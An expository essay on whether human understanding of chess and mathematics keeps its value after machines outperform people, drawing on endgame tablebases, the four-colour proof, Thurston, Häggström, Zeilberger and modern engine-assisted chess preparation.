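# The value of understanding chess and mathematics after machines outperform people

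## What it means to understand a game or a theorem

People study chess and mathematics for years, often with no practical purpose, and computers now outperform them at both. Chess programs have beaten the strongest human players since 1997, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. If a machine can supply a better move or a correct proof on request, what does a person gain by understanding the position or the theorem? Discussions of this often confuse the question of whether understanding keeps its value for the person who has it with the question of whether society will keep paying people to pursue it. A yes to the first does not settle the second.

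A chess engine is a program that searches the possible continuations of a position and scores the positions it reaches. The score, called the evaluation, is given either as a chance of winning or in pawns, where +1.0 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. It is an estimate, because no engine can search chess to the end. A tablebase lists the exact result under perfect play and the best moves for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A computer builds it by working backwards from checkmate. A tablebase is the purest example of an oracle, a source that always gives the right answer without explaining it.

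The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, measures playing strength. A player's expected score against an opponent depends only on the gap between their ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91.

A mathematical proof derives a conclusion from axioms and earlier theorems by steps that follow with certainty. Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language and skip whatever a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof spells out every step in an artificial language with fixed rules. Such proofs can be enormously long, and a single error invalidates one, as the logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) notes in *Mathematical Understanding*. Mathematicians therefore check them with a proof assistant, software such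 as Lean that verifies every step.

### The board with two corners missing

Removing two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them exactly? Someone who tries laying dominoes will keep getting stuck, and the mathematician Asvin G. points out in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* that one failed arrangement reveals almost nothing about the rest. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and no exact covering is possible.

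A computer can settle the puzzle without the colours, but its search proves that no tiling exists only if it rules out every arrangement. Computer scientists run such searches with SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a set of constraints. Here each variable stands for one possible domino position, and the constraints require exactly one domino on every square. A standard solver's proof for a 20 × 20 board without two opposite corners has more than 65 million clauses, or single lines, according to *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026). The colouring argument for that board is as short as before, with 198 and 200 in place of 30 and 32.

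A person who has run those 65 million lines through a checker knows that the tiling is impossible but not why, and is no better placed to deal with a 22 × 22 board, where the solver must start afresh. Bryant and colleagues also describe proofs that build in the reason, designed by people who already knew about the colours. These proofs weight each horizontal domino 1 or 2 according to the colour of its left-hand square and add up the weights column by column, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. This remainder has to stay the same from column to column, but it comes out wrong at the last one. Proofs of this kind reach a 140 × 140 board before they pass one million clauses.

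Understanding is a grasp of why something holds, good enough that one can explain it and use it in new cases. Variations on the domino problem can test this. If the two missing squares have different colours, counting colours no longer rules out a tiling, and the expository paper *Tilings* shows that one always exists. Colours alternate along a closed path through all 64 squares, so removing two squares of opposite colour leaves stretches of even length, which dominoes laid end to end can fill. Another variation asks whether strips of four squares can cover a 10 × 10 board. Ordinary chessboard colouring doesn't help, because every strip covers two black squares and two white. Someone who has understood the domino argument will look for a better colouring, and one that works uses four colours, according to whether a square's row and column numbers are odd or even. Each strip then covers an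 even number of squares of every colour, but the board has 25 of each, so the strips cannot cover it.

Avigad builds his account of understanding on transfer of this sort. To understand a proof, he argues, is to have certain abilities, including the ability to discover that proof and others like it. Checking the steps falls short, and he quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most readers also want to know why the steps come in one order and not another. His own example starts from 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is 7² + 4², again a sum of two squares, and this always happens. One proof just multiplies out:

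(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

The product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares. One proof is the identity (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², which anyone with school algebra can verify, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Each has a norm, a² + b², so a sum of two squares is the same thing as a norm. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, and the theorem follows. This proof also explains where the identity comes from, since (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i. Mathematicians would have no use for the second proof if they wanted only certainty. William Thurston drew the same distinction between certainty and understanding when he wrote about the first large computer proofs.

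The ending of king and pawn against king shows the same contrast in chess. A tablebase lists each position as won or drawn. A player can instead learn the rule that White wins, whoever is to move, when White's king is on the sixth rank directly in front of its pawn, unless the pawn is on an edge file. The rule works because the king can then drive the defender off the pawn's path. It covers several hundred table entries, and a person can remember it during a game.

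Asvin G. stresses that a single mathematical problem can require an idea that does not yet exist, while a single chess position hardly ever does. A strong chess player calculates using a stock of learned ideas, such as a "bad bishop". In mathematics, for example, the language of domino placements does not include colour, so somebody had to introduce it.

### Use, winning and the thing itself

People study chess or mathematics because it is useful, because they want to win, or for its own sake. Philosophers call usefulness instrumental value, the value a thing has for what it brings about, such as a safe bridge, a secure message, a salary or a prize. In mathematics, the closest thing to winning is being the first to prove something. Studying either subject for its own sake is harder to define, and philosophers have tried to do so in different ways.

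In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) imagines a clever seven-year-old who badly wants candy but has no particular wish to learn chess. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy a week for playing and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. In time, one hopes, the child comes to care about what chess itself offers, which is a particular analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. A child who cheats after that loses by it. MacIntyre calls candy, money and prestige external goods, because there are always other ways to get them. The skill and imagination are internal goods, which a person can have only by taking part in chess or something very like it, and which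 only people with that experience are competent to judge. He says physics, chemistry and biology also have internal goods, and mathematics fits his definition equally well.

A child who plays chess for candy and secretly consults an engine still gets the candy, but misses the other benefits of playing. *Missing the point?* (2026), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, applies the argument to students who use generative AI uncritically: they may still get the credential, but not the judgement and intellectual development that the work would have given them.

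Bernard Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, explains why someone would freely turn down such help. On his definition, to play a game is to pursue some state of affairs under rules that exclude easier ways of reaching it, and to accept those rules just because they make the activity possible. He later shortened this to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits imagines himself in a labyrinth when a friend appears overhead in a helicopter and offers him a lift. He would accept if he merely wanted to be outside, but not if he wanted to find his way out of the labyrinth.

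In chess he separates three things: the position in which the enemy king cannot escape, the win, which is reaching that position by legal moves, and the activity of trying to win. A player might reach the position with an illegal knight move, but that would not be a win. Chess is a slightly awkward example because nobody can describe checkmate without the rules of chess, whereas a ball can lie in a hole even if golf doesn't exist. The point about the helicopter still holds, and a player who refuses an engine's help during a game is like someone who refuses the helicopter.

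The definition leaves open what the player wants. In achievement play, as C. Thi Nguyen (2019) calls it in *Games and the Art of Agency*, someone wants the win, either for its own sake or for the money or honour that follows. In striving play, someone takes on the wish to win for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen uses his racquetball games with his spouse to argue that striving play occurs. If the two were evenly matched and a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he could reasonably refuse because the lessons would spoil the games, even though he tries as hard as he can to win each one. That refusal would make no sense for someone who wanted as many wins as possible. Nguyen also thinks the struggle has its own beauty. Spectators can admire an elegant chess move, but only the player feels their abilities just barely meet the problem.

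Nguyen cautions that striving play need not be play for its own sake. A person may run marathons for their health and not care where they finish. Some uses of an activity therefore depend on doing it oneself.

In his half of *Games and the Good*, a paper with Tasioulas, the philosopher Thomas Hurka also gives an argument that understanding is worth having whoever reached the result first. Each item of knowledge gets one unit of value, plus one for every other item it helps to explain, directly or indirectly. Seven unconnected facts are worth seven units. If one of the seven explains two others, and each of those explains two more, the total is 7 + 3 + 3 + 4 × 1 = 17. Hurka calls the numbers artificial, and they cannot prove that explanation adds value, because the scoring is built on that assumption. But they do show that the value would lie in the connections inside one person's head. Under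 this scoring, a true theorem from an oracle adds only one unit until somebody sees what it explains.

### What a stronger machine takes away

When understanding is useful only for getting an answer, a machine that supplies the answer can replace it. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true, and a correct proof from a machine serves as well as one from a colleague. Machines don't threaten the benefits that come from the activity itself, such as a runner's health, because people have to do the activity themselves to get them.

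Machines affect competition differently in chess and mathematics. Chess rules can forbid engines, so two people can still find out which of them plays better. Mathematics has no such rule, so once a machine has proved a theorem, a mathematician who was working to prove it first no longer can.

The internal goods of chess and mathematics seem safe from machines almost by definition, since a person can't get them through someone or something else. Chess did not get easier for people when engines mastered it, and Hurka counts difficulty itself as a source of value. Beauty, which the mathematician G. H. Hardy called the first test of mathematics, is a less certain case, because people can also admire it in a machine's work.

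One objection is that a game loses its interest once someone has solved it. The philosopher Christopher Yorke makes a version of this objection against Suits, who held that people in a utopia of perfect machines would spend their time on games. Yorke expects chess to bore them, because they would have endless hours to study it and everything knowable might be known. John Danaher replies on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) that a machine could solve a game without people being able to understand the solution. Noughts and crosses is dull because a child can remember how to force a draw, but nobody could memorize a chess tablebase.

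Danaher also draws a less comfortable conclusion for mathematicians from Suits's utopia. He argues that when machines can do a task for us, doing it ourselves means choosing an unnecessary obstacle, so the activity becomes a game, and he includes scientific research. Until recently, a mathematician struggling with an open problem had no machine that could solve it instead. Some will find the struggle just as good when they could simply ask a machine for the answer. Others may find that they valued discovering something nobody knew, and they would lose part of what they cared about. Philosophical argument cannot establish how many mathematicians belong to each group.

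MacIntyre distinguishes a practice, such as chess or physics, from the institutions that support it, such as clubs, laboratories and universities. Institutions deal in money and status, and he holds that no practice lasts long without them. A machine that made human theorem-proving useless might therefore leave the internal goods of the practice intact but still end the salaries that let people reach them. If only participants can recognise such goods, outsiders would find it hard to judge the loss.

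This suggests that machines will take away the value of supplying answers and, in mathematics, of being first, but that understanding will remain about as valuable to the person who has it. The claim is testable. If it is true, chess players should have kept studying after 1997 for reasons that engines did not affect, and mathematicians in 2026 should worry more about credit and jobs than about whether theorems are still worth thinking about. Evidence against it would include players who gave up study because the engine already had the answer, and mathematicians who lost interest in a problem once a machine solved it.

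## 1976 to 2007: the first machine results that people could not follow

Computers produced results that people accepted but could not follow long before they outperformed people at chess or mathematics. In 1976, a program completed the proof of a theorem about colouring maps. In chess, the clearest case came in 1983, when a computed table contradicted what books had taught for over a century about an ending with two bishops. The best chess programs of the time still lost to grandmasters, and no program could do mathematical research on its own. Debate over these results was mostly about understanding, not yet about machines outperforming people.

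### Four colours

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours. Francis Guthrie, a student in London, suggested it in 1852, but nobody proved it until 1976.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved the four colour theorem by contradiction. They assumed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. This map can't have a country with three or fewer neighbours. If it did, merging that country into a neighbour would give a smaller map that can be coloured with four colours. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for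 it, so the original map wouldn't need five.

A country with four neighbours is harder to colour, because the neighbours may have all four colours between them. For example, the northern neighbour may be red, the eastern blue, the southern green and the western yellow. If no chain of adjoining red and green countries connects the northern neighbour to the southern one, swapping red and green along every such chain from the north turns the northern neighbour green and frees red. If a chain connects them, it forms a ring with the uncoloured country that separates east from west. No chain of blue and yellow countries can then connect the eastern neighbour to the western one, so swapping those two colours along the chains from the east frees blue.

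A country with five neighbours is the hard case, and nobody can avoid it. If exactly three countries meet at every corner of a map, counting the sea as a country, and each country scores 6 minus the number of its neighbours, Euler's formula implies that the scores add up to 12. Some country must therefore have a positive score, which means five neighbours or fewer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument for the five-neighbour case that made two colour swaps at once, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the two swaps can interfere with each other.

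Appel and Haken used a long list of larger patches of countries, called configurations, instead of the single country with five neighbours. They had to show that every map contains at least one patch on the list, and that a smallest map needing five colours contains none. For the first part they treated the scores as charges and moved charge between nearby countries by fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so some country always ends up with positive charge. They chose the rules and the list together so that such a country always lies in or next to a listed patch. For the second part a computer went through the colourings of the ring of countries around each patch. It verified that every colouring that could come from a smaller map can be extended across the patch, after swaps if necessary. The largest ring they allowed, with 14 countries, has 199,291 essentially different colourings.

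According to experimentalmath.info, Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four color theorem on 21 June 1976, with 1,936 configurations that they later reduced to 1,476. The Illinois mathematics department put "Four colors suffice" on its postmark. The computer scientist Richard Lipton (2009) recalls in *The Four Color Theorem* that Yale's mathematicians quickly invited Haken to speak and that the room was full. He writes that the proof relies on the computer in a way that makes it impossible for humans to check.

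That complaint combines a worry about whether the proof is right with a wish to know why the theorem is true. Math Scholar's *Are humans or computers better at mathematics?* reports that people found flaws in the 1976 proof and that a corrected one was complete only in 1995. In 2005 another team formalised the theorem in the proof assistant Coq, which removed most of the remaining doubt. John D. Cook writes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that everyone is now satisfied that the theorem is true, but nobody has a proof that lets a reader see why four colours are enough. People were still dissatisfied after most of the doubt was gone, so doubt can't have been the main cause.

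In a 2013 discussion reproduced on the blog Nanopolitan (2013), the mathematician Efim Zelmanov still cited the four-colour theorem as a reason for pessimism about machine proofs, because a proof is whatever all mathematicians consider a proof. The theorem now has a proof by that standard. Michael Atiyah set a standard that is harder to meet when he said in the same discussion, "We aim to get understanding in mathematics."

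Short proofs can also be hard to follow. In 1996 William McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about 60 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that the proof took half a page but used substitutions so strange that no human had found them. A reader can check the algebra and still have no idea why someone would think of those substitutions.

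Mathematicians learned more from the four-colour proof than some critics acknowledged. Bill Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition in math & chess*, wrote that the proof gives mathematics a single bit of information, the fact that the theorem is true. But graph theorists have since used the charge-moving method on many other colouring problems. They learned much more from the part of the proof that people had designed and could explain than from the thousand or so case checks.

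### Endings solved backwards

A computer builds a tablebase by listing every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black. It first marks the checkmates. It then marks as won for White every position from which White can move to a marked one. Next it marks as lost for Black every position in which all legal Black moves lead to positions marked as won for White. The program repeats the last two steps, moving further from mate each time, until a pass adds nothing new. The positions still unmarked are draws. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the smaller tables first.

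A table for two bishops against a knight needs about 121 million entries for each side to move, because the two kings have 462 essentially different placements after accounting for symmetry and each of the other three pieces can stand on 64 squares. That was a lot of storage in the early 1980s, but it was achievable. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had already tabulated queen against rook. That settled a dispute with the chess master David Levy over whether such tables were feasible, according to ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*.

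Even queen against rook, which books treated as a routine win for the queen, was harder than players thought. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win it against Thompson's table within the fifty moves the rules allow. He failed, from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves. He then studied the ending for about two weeks, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

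The ending of two bishops against a knight was a worse embarrassment. Since Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz's analysis of 1851, books had taught that the side with the knight could draw by reaching a safe set-up near a corner. Thompson's table of 1983 showed that the bishops win from almost everywhere, in up to 66 moves. Under the fifty-move rule, the defender could claim a draw before the longest wins were complete. The International Chess Federation raised the limit for several endings during the 1980s, then went back to fifty moves for all endings in 1992. The table listed the right move in every position but gave no general plan for winning, and chess players didn't have one either.

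It is hard to get a plan out of such a table. Dubuque reports that John Roycroft, an English expert on composed endgame studies, came to understand one endgame database only with enormous effort and the help of inductive-learning programs, which look for rules that fit a set of examples.

People can still get some use from a table even if they learn only whether a position is won or drawn. Readers of Kling and Horwitz had little reason to look for a way to win with two bishops against a knight, but after 1983 players knew that a win existed and that a method might be worth looking for.

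Other endings were even harder for people to understand. In a table for queen and pawn against queen that E. A. Komissarchik and A. L. Futer computed in 1974, the white king circles the board more than once before the pawn can safely promote. The artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie, quoted by Dubuque, reported that qualified students of that result thought people were unlikely ever to understand the reasons in detail. A later table contained a win with rook and knight against two knights that takes 262 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, quoted by Texas A&M University, found that a grandmaster understands these moves no better than a beginner, though "every move is the truth". In a position that could have arisen from a 2010 game between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov, White can force mate in 99 moves, and the only winning move is a quiet sideways king move. Lipton (2010)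 admits in *Can we solve chess one day* that neither he nor his co-author understands it.

Dubuque guessed from such cases that perfect chess may have no structure a person could extract, and that the table itself might be the shortest description of how to play. One reader, Henry Baker, pointed out that the table can't be the shortest description, since the program that generates it is far shorter. Another, Marc Le Brun, thought Dubuque had given up too early. Le Brun wanted to know which endings allow a theory with only a few exceptions, and he suspected that a method that wins a few moves later than the table might be much simpler.

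The English grandmaster John Nunn, who has a doctorate in mathematics, had already started on the work that Le Brun wanted. He used Thompson's tables for three books, *Secrets of Rook Endings* (1992), *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* (1994) and *Secrets of Minor-Piece Endings* (1995). He looked for, among other things, reciprocal zugzwangs, positions in which each side would prefer the other to move. A simple example has a white king on e5, a white pawn on e4 and a black king on e7. If Black has to move, the king must give way and White wins, but if White has to move, the game is drawn. An ending with millions of positions may depend on a modest number of these. Players who know them can work out in advance which ones to aim for, which they could not do from a list of best moves alone.

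Nunn's books show what a person can add to a correct table. He decided which positions were typical, which rules were worth remembering and which exceptions a player could safely ignore. He also found from the table that some sensible-sounding rules were false. This method worked better for some endings than others. Club players learn rules for rook and pawn against rook, but for rook and knight against two knights, people still have little beyond the table itself.

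### The field that Thurston emptied

The mathematician William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, gave the best-known account of the understanding that people find lacking in a computer proof. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he rejects the idea that mathematicians exist to produce theorems, and asks how they advance human understanding of mathematics. He thinks the four-colour controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof, and the later history of the theorem supports him. He also describes people new to computers who print the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't want the list.

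Thurston uses the derivative to show how much a list of theorems leaves out. One can think of a derivative as a slope, a speed, a set of rules for manipulating formulas, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or what the curve looks like under stronger and stronger magnification. He gives seven ways of thinking about it, then jumps to number 37, which uses the language of modern geometry and will baffle most readers. People can think about the derivative differently even when their definitions agree exactly. A student who knows only the rules for formulas may get every exercise right without seeing why a speed is a derivative.

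His strongest evidence comes from his own career. As a graduate student he began to work on foliations, which divide a space into thin layers somewhat like the pages of a book, and he soon proved a series of dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject. Mathematicians told him they had heard, or given, advice to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some meant this as a compliment. He didn't believe the interesting questions had run out. He thought that by 1994 few people understood the subject as well as its experts had when it was active.

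He gives two reasons. First, he wrote up his results in a formidable style that assumed background few readers had, so newcomers could not enter the field. Second, he thought other people wanted answers from him, but they wanted to understand the subject themselves and, because of how the profession works, to earn credit for their own theorems.

William Thurston took a different approach when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, concentrated on explaining how he thought, and was slow to publish everything he could prove. This left results for others to prove, and the subject thrived.

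This account is one man's memory of two subjects that also differed in other ways. The second drew on more branches of mathematics, and Thurston was more famous by then. He was also defending his work on three-dimensional spaces, which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited as an example of speculation running ahead of proof. *On proof and progress* was his answer to them, a context that *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says readers often forget. Jaffe and Quinn's reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, warns that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience to what others need. In *As Thurston Says*, Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor (2020) compare his essay with accounts by equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers in their work and describe that work quite differently.

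The story about foliations involves no machines, but it is useful for thinking about them because one very fast prover who explained too little was enough to drive people out of a subject still full of questions. Something similar might have happened with map colouring. In a discussion under John Baez's post *Interview with Manin* (2009), David Roberts recalled a remark that Appel and Haken had spoiled the field, because brilliant mathematicians could no longer be first and the only proof was ugly. Roberts thought this short-sighted, and another commenter pointed out that people had since found more manageable proofs. The number theorist Yuri Manin, whose interview started the discussion, feared a similar outcome for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He thought the first proof might be poor and uninteresting and still win every prize.

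Thurston half-jokingly defines mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics", which excludes machines from the start. But even if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, they need not make the discoveries or write the explanations themselves. This gap in his argument hardly mattered in 1994, since the machine proofs of that time explained nothing.

### Questions for an oracle

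The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2007), in *Objective Truth versus Human Understanding in Mathematics and in Chess*, took up Thurston's idea with thought experiments about computer oracles. He wanted to balance the view, which he admits he sometimes holds, that mathematics is purely a quest for objective truth. According to randomprocessed, a mathematician's blog that agrees with him, he believes that numbers exist independently of people and also that no machine, however advanced, will replace the human way of understanding mathematics. The two beliefs are compatible because mathematics as people practise it includes more than the truths an oracle could report.

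In chess the oracle would be a tablebase for all 32 pieces. Thompson used to explain his work with a parable in which God computes that table, and ChessBase's *Is chess more complete than life?* (2007) presented the mathematician Christian Hesse's thoughts on the same idea. If the oracle gives only the result of each position, its owner can test every legal move and never turn a won position into a draw or a loss, but may move from one won position to another forever without getting closer to mate. If it also gives the distance to mate, the owner can play perfectly, and no grandmaster could hope to beat them. Without the oracle, the owner plays no better than before.

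A mathematical oracle would answer "true" or "false" to any statement. Mathematicians could locate a number by repeatedly asking whether it lies above or below some value, halving the range each time, and they could test a promising lemma before spending a year trying to prove it. Someone would still have to think of the lemma and recognise which true statements explain something, since most do not. In the domino puzzle, an oracle would confirm that no tiling exists and that 30 and 32 are different, but it would not suggest colouring the board.

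The randomprocessed author also imagines a machine that could solve every differential equation of a large class, with solutions a few thousand pages long. He thinks mathematicians, engineers and physicists would all refuse to call these answers, and that only a robot would insist they were. People ask for a formula to see how a quantity behaves, so what counts as an answer depends partly on what people can understand. He may be too confident about the engineers, who could be happy to have a computer calculate numbers from the formula.

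The oracle thought experiment works against the view that a complete list of truths would leave mathematicians with nothing to do. The argument is weaker for a machine that also proposes the lemma and explains the proof, and it can't settle what such a machine would leave for people to do.

Häggström later found the broader defence of mathematics unconvincing. In *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), he discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that a discovery is worth only what we gain by having it earlier than we otherwise would. If machines will soon prove the great theorems anyway, a human proof a few years sooner is worth little unless something urgent depends on it. The best objection Häggström can think of is that the value lies in the process, which ordinary human beings must carry out. He calls this arbitrary and "more than a little anthropochauvinistic". He also doubts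 that it would persuade taxpayers, because few people besides professional mathematicians can enjoy Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the argument comes close to asking the public to pay for mathematicians' enjoyment.

When a reader replied that proven theorems are only a by-product of the struggle to understand, Häggström agreed, but asked why unenhanced humans, rather than machines, had to do the understanding and organising too. A person's own understanding does need a human, because nobody can understand something on another's behalf. It is much harder to justify paying people from taxes to do this work, and his objection concerns that justification.

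He accepts that people may care who made something. As an amateur player he enjoys the games of world champions, and he feels nothing like the same thrill when two much stronger programs play each other. He suspected that mathematics has too small an audience to benefit from this interest. In 2026, Häggström's *On chess and mathematics* still stressed how differently the two activities fit into society.

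Häggström's own example also exposes a weakness in Bostrom's measure. His friends Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of a problem known as Parisi's conjecture on the same day as a rival group. Neither team made the result arrive any earlier than it otherwise would have, so by Bostrom's measure each team's work was worthless, though together they were valuable. Häggström gets this odd result by assuming that two different proofs are worth no more than one, an assumption he calls plainly false. A second proof can give people another way to understand a result, even though it establishes no new truth.

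### Zeilberger's contrary view

Doron Zeilberger, a Rutgers mathematician who lists his computer as a co-author, thinks his colleagues are sentimental about all this. In *Opinion 51* (2003), a short polemic on his website, he says he understands the four-colour theorem perfectly. The theorem follows because a certain set of configurations is unavoidable and each member is reducible. He considers the rest routine checking, and he doesn't care how a computer does it, any more than he cares how a computer found the factors of a 400-digit number.

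Zeilberger develops the idea in *Opinion 84* (2007), which distinguishes local understanding, or following a proof line by line, from global understanding, or grasping its overall design and central ideas. Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have never read, so they have lost local understanding of most of what they rely on. Zeilberger wants them to stop regretting this loss and settle for "meta-understanding", which means understanding the algorithm that produced a proof, or even the algorithm that produced that algorithm. People would design the programs that do the thinking. In his view, a mathematician who has to think too hard is probably on the wrong track.

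Zeilberger has a good case on reliability. *Opinion 112* (2010) compares two papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The editors took years to accept Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, but only a couple of months to accept a human proof by Daniel Biss, which turned out to be seriously flawed. Two papers are hardly a fair sample, but the 2005 formalisation of the four-colour theorem supports the same conclusion. Thurston also values reliability, and says that people sometimes need a validated result just to quote it.

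The comparison with a 400-digit number is less convincing. If a program finds two factors, multiplying them together fully explains why the number is composite. The four-colour theorem is about infinitely many maps, and people expect a reason that covers them all. Zeilberger would rightly answer that nothing guarantees such a reason exists. Kurt Gödel's work implies that some short statements have only enormously long proofs. The four-colour theorem may have no short explanation, though fifty years without one doesn't prove that.

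Chess offers a cleaner test of meta-understanding. The algorithm that builds a tablebase takes one paragraph to describe, and a reader who follows it knows why every entry is correct, but it doesn't teach them how to win with two bishops against a knight. This counts against Zeilberger's 1999 claim that you really understand something only after you have programmed it yourself. Browne learned enough to win queen against rook by studying the ending for two weeks. In mathematics, understanding the algorithm is sometimes more useful because people can do something new with it, as they could by reusing the method of the four-colour proof on other problems.

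Zeilberger also wants people to keep looking for a human proof of the four-colour theorem, because he hopes that they will fail. Any theorem that people can prove unaided is shallow in his sense, so repeated failure would be evidence that this one is deep. When two friends posted a proof that didn't use computers, he hoped that it was wrong, and he later happily reported that they had retracted it. Few mathematicians would share his hope, but it is consistent with valuing mathematics for reaching truths that nobody can understand.

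Zeilberger doesn't expect people to stop doing mathematics. In 2007 he wrote that they might design algorithms for another hundred years, and after that could do pencil-and-paper mathematics as a harmless pastime, as people now spend an hour on a Sudoku that a computer solves in nanoseconds. This is close to what Suits would predict, and Zeilberger concedes more here than he seems to notice. The hour is worth spending only for someone who wants to work out the puzzle, so in his future people still seek some of the old, local understanding for pleasure, though it is much harder to see why a university would pay for it.

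Zeilberger kept to this view in *Opinions of Doron Zeilberger*. In a 2016 title he lists tic-tac-toe, checkers, chess and Go and predicts that mathematics is next, and in a 2024 title he tells several eminent colleagues that their essays on proof and computers will soon be obsolete. Machines advanced faster than he had predicted. In 2003 he had named the Riemann hypothesis as a possible example of a truth too deep for unaided humans, and in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude. The announcement was four pages long, as Christina Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, and the formal proof was 17 million lines of Lean.

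## 1997 to 2026: how strong players work with engines that beat them

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov had beaten it 4–2 the year before. He resigned the second game of the 1997 match, and analysts told him the next day that he could probably have forced a draw by checking endlessly. He said he had assumed the machine would not allow that.

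Deep Blue ran on special hardware that examined about 200 million positions a second, and nobody outside IBM could train with it. Programs for ordinary computers took a few more years to surpass the best players. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, put the best publicly available program at 2712 Elo in 2002 and at 2872 in 2006, which no person had reached by then. Late in 2006 the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program anyone could buy, and overlooked a mate in one in one of the games.

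Stockfish, a free engine that runs on a laptop, has an estimated rating of 3645, according to *Chess_db* (2026). The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, which the psychologist Tom Stafford cites in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. For a gap of 763 rating points, the Elo formula predicts that Carlsen at his best would score about 0.012 points a game against Stockfish, or two or three draws and no wins in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines, and few games link their ratings to human ones.

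### Seconds, files and awkward moves

A player preparing for a world championship match works with a team of other strong players, called seconds. ChessBase's *The hour of the seconds* (2026) reported that Nodirbek Abdusattorov, one of the world's best players, is helping his Uzbek compatriot Javokhir Sindarov, the challenger in the 2026 match. Seconds do much of their work at a computer. A second takes an opening, runs an engine on a powerful rented machine, sometimes for hours on one position, and explores whatever looks promising. The second records the results in a file, a branching tree of moves with notes on each side's aims. The player learns and rehearses the file, and on the day of a game reviews the branches the opponent is most likely to choose.

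The tree of opening moves grows too fast for anyone to learn all of it. If the opponent has three sensible replies at each turn and the preparation file holds one answer to each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lines after ten moves. Many of those lines reach the same positions, and the team can leave out the unlikely ones, but in most games the players reach positions outside the file while the result is still undecided. From then on the player has to know why the moves in the file were good.

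The seconds also have to choose among the engine's suggestions, and its first choice is often a poor one against a human, because its evaluation assumes that both sides will play the best moves from then on. Suppose an engine gives White a slight advantage in one line, but Black has several good replies at every turn, and White can expect 0.55 points. The engine rates another line as equal, but Black must find five hard moves in a row to hold the draw. A strong opponent who finds each move with probability 0.9 will find all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. White then draws 59% of the time, wins the rest, and can expect about 0.70 points. In this invented example, a team might choose the line that the engine rates lower. Real games seem to follow a similar pattern. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a reproducible skew in human results from positions that engines assess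 as equal.

Such a line loses its value once the opponent has it on file too, because the opponent can then play the five hard moves from memory, and White is back to 0.5. This is why players guard their files and care so much about surprise. In a survey in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), every respondent agreed that surprise and variability still matter in games between people, although 60% thought heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles more alike.

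An ordinary engine's evaluation doesn't show which moves a person will find hard. Programs such as Maia, which learned to predict human moves instead of the best ones, now supply some of this understanding. A player's second still has to judge what a particular opponent will dislike and whether the player will be comfortable in the resulting position.

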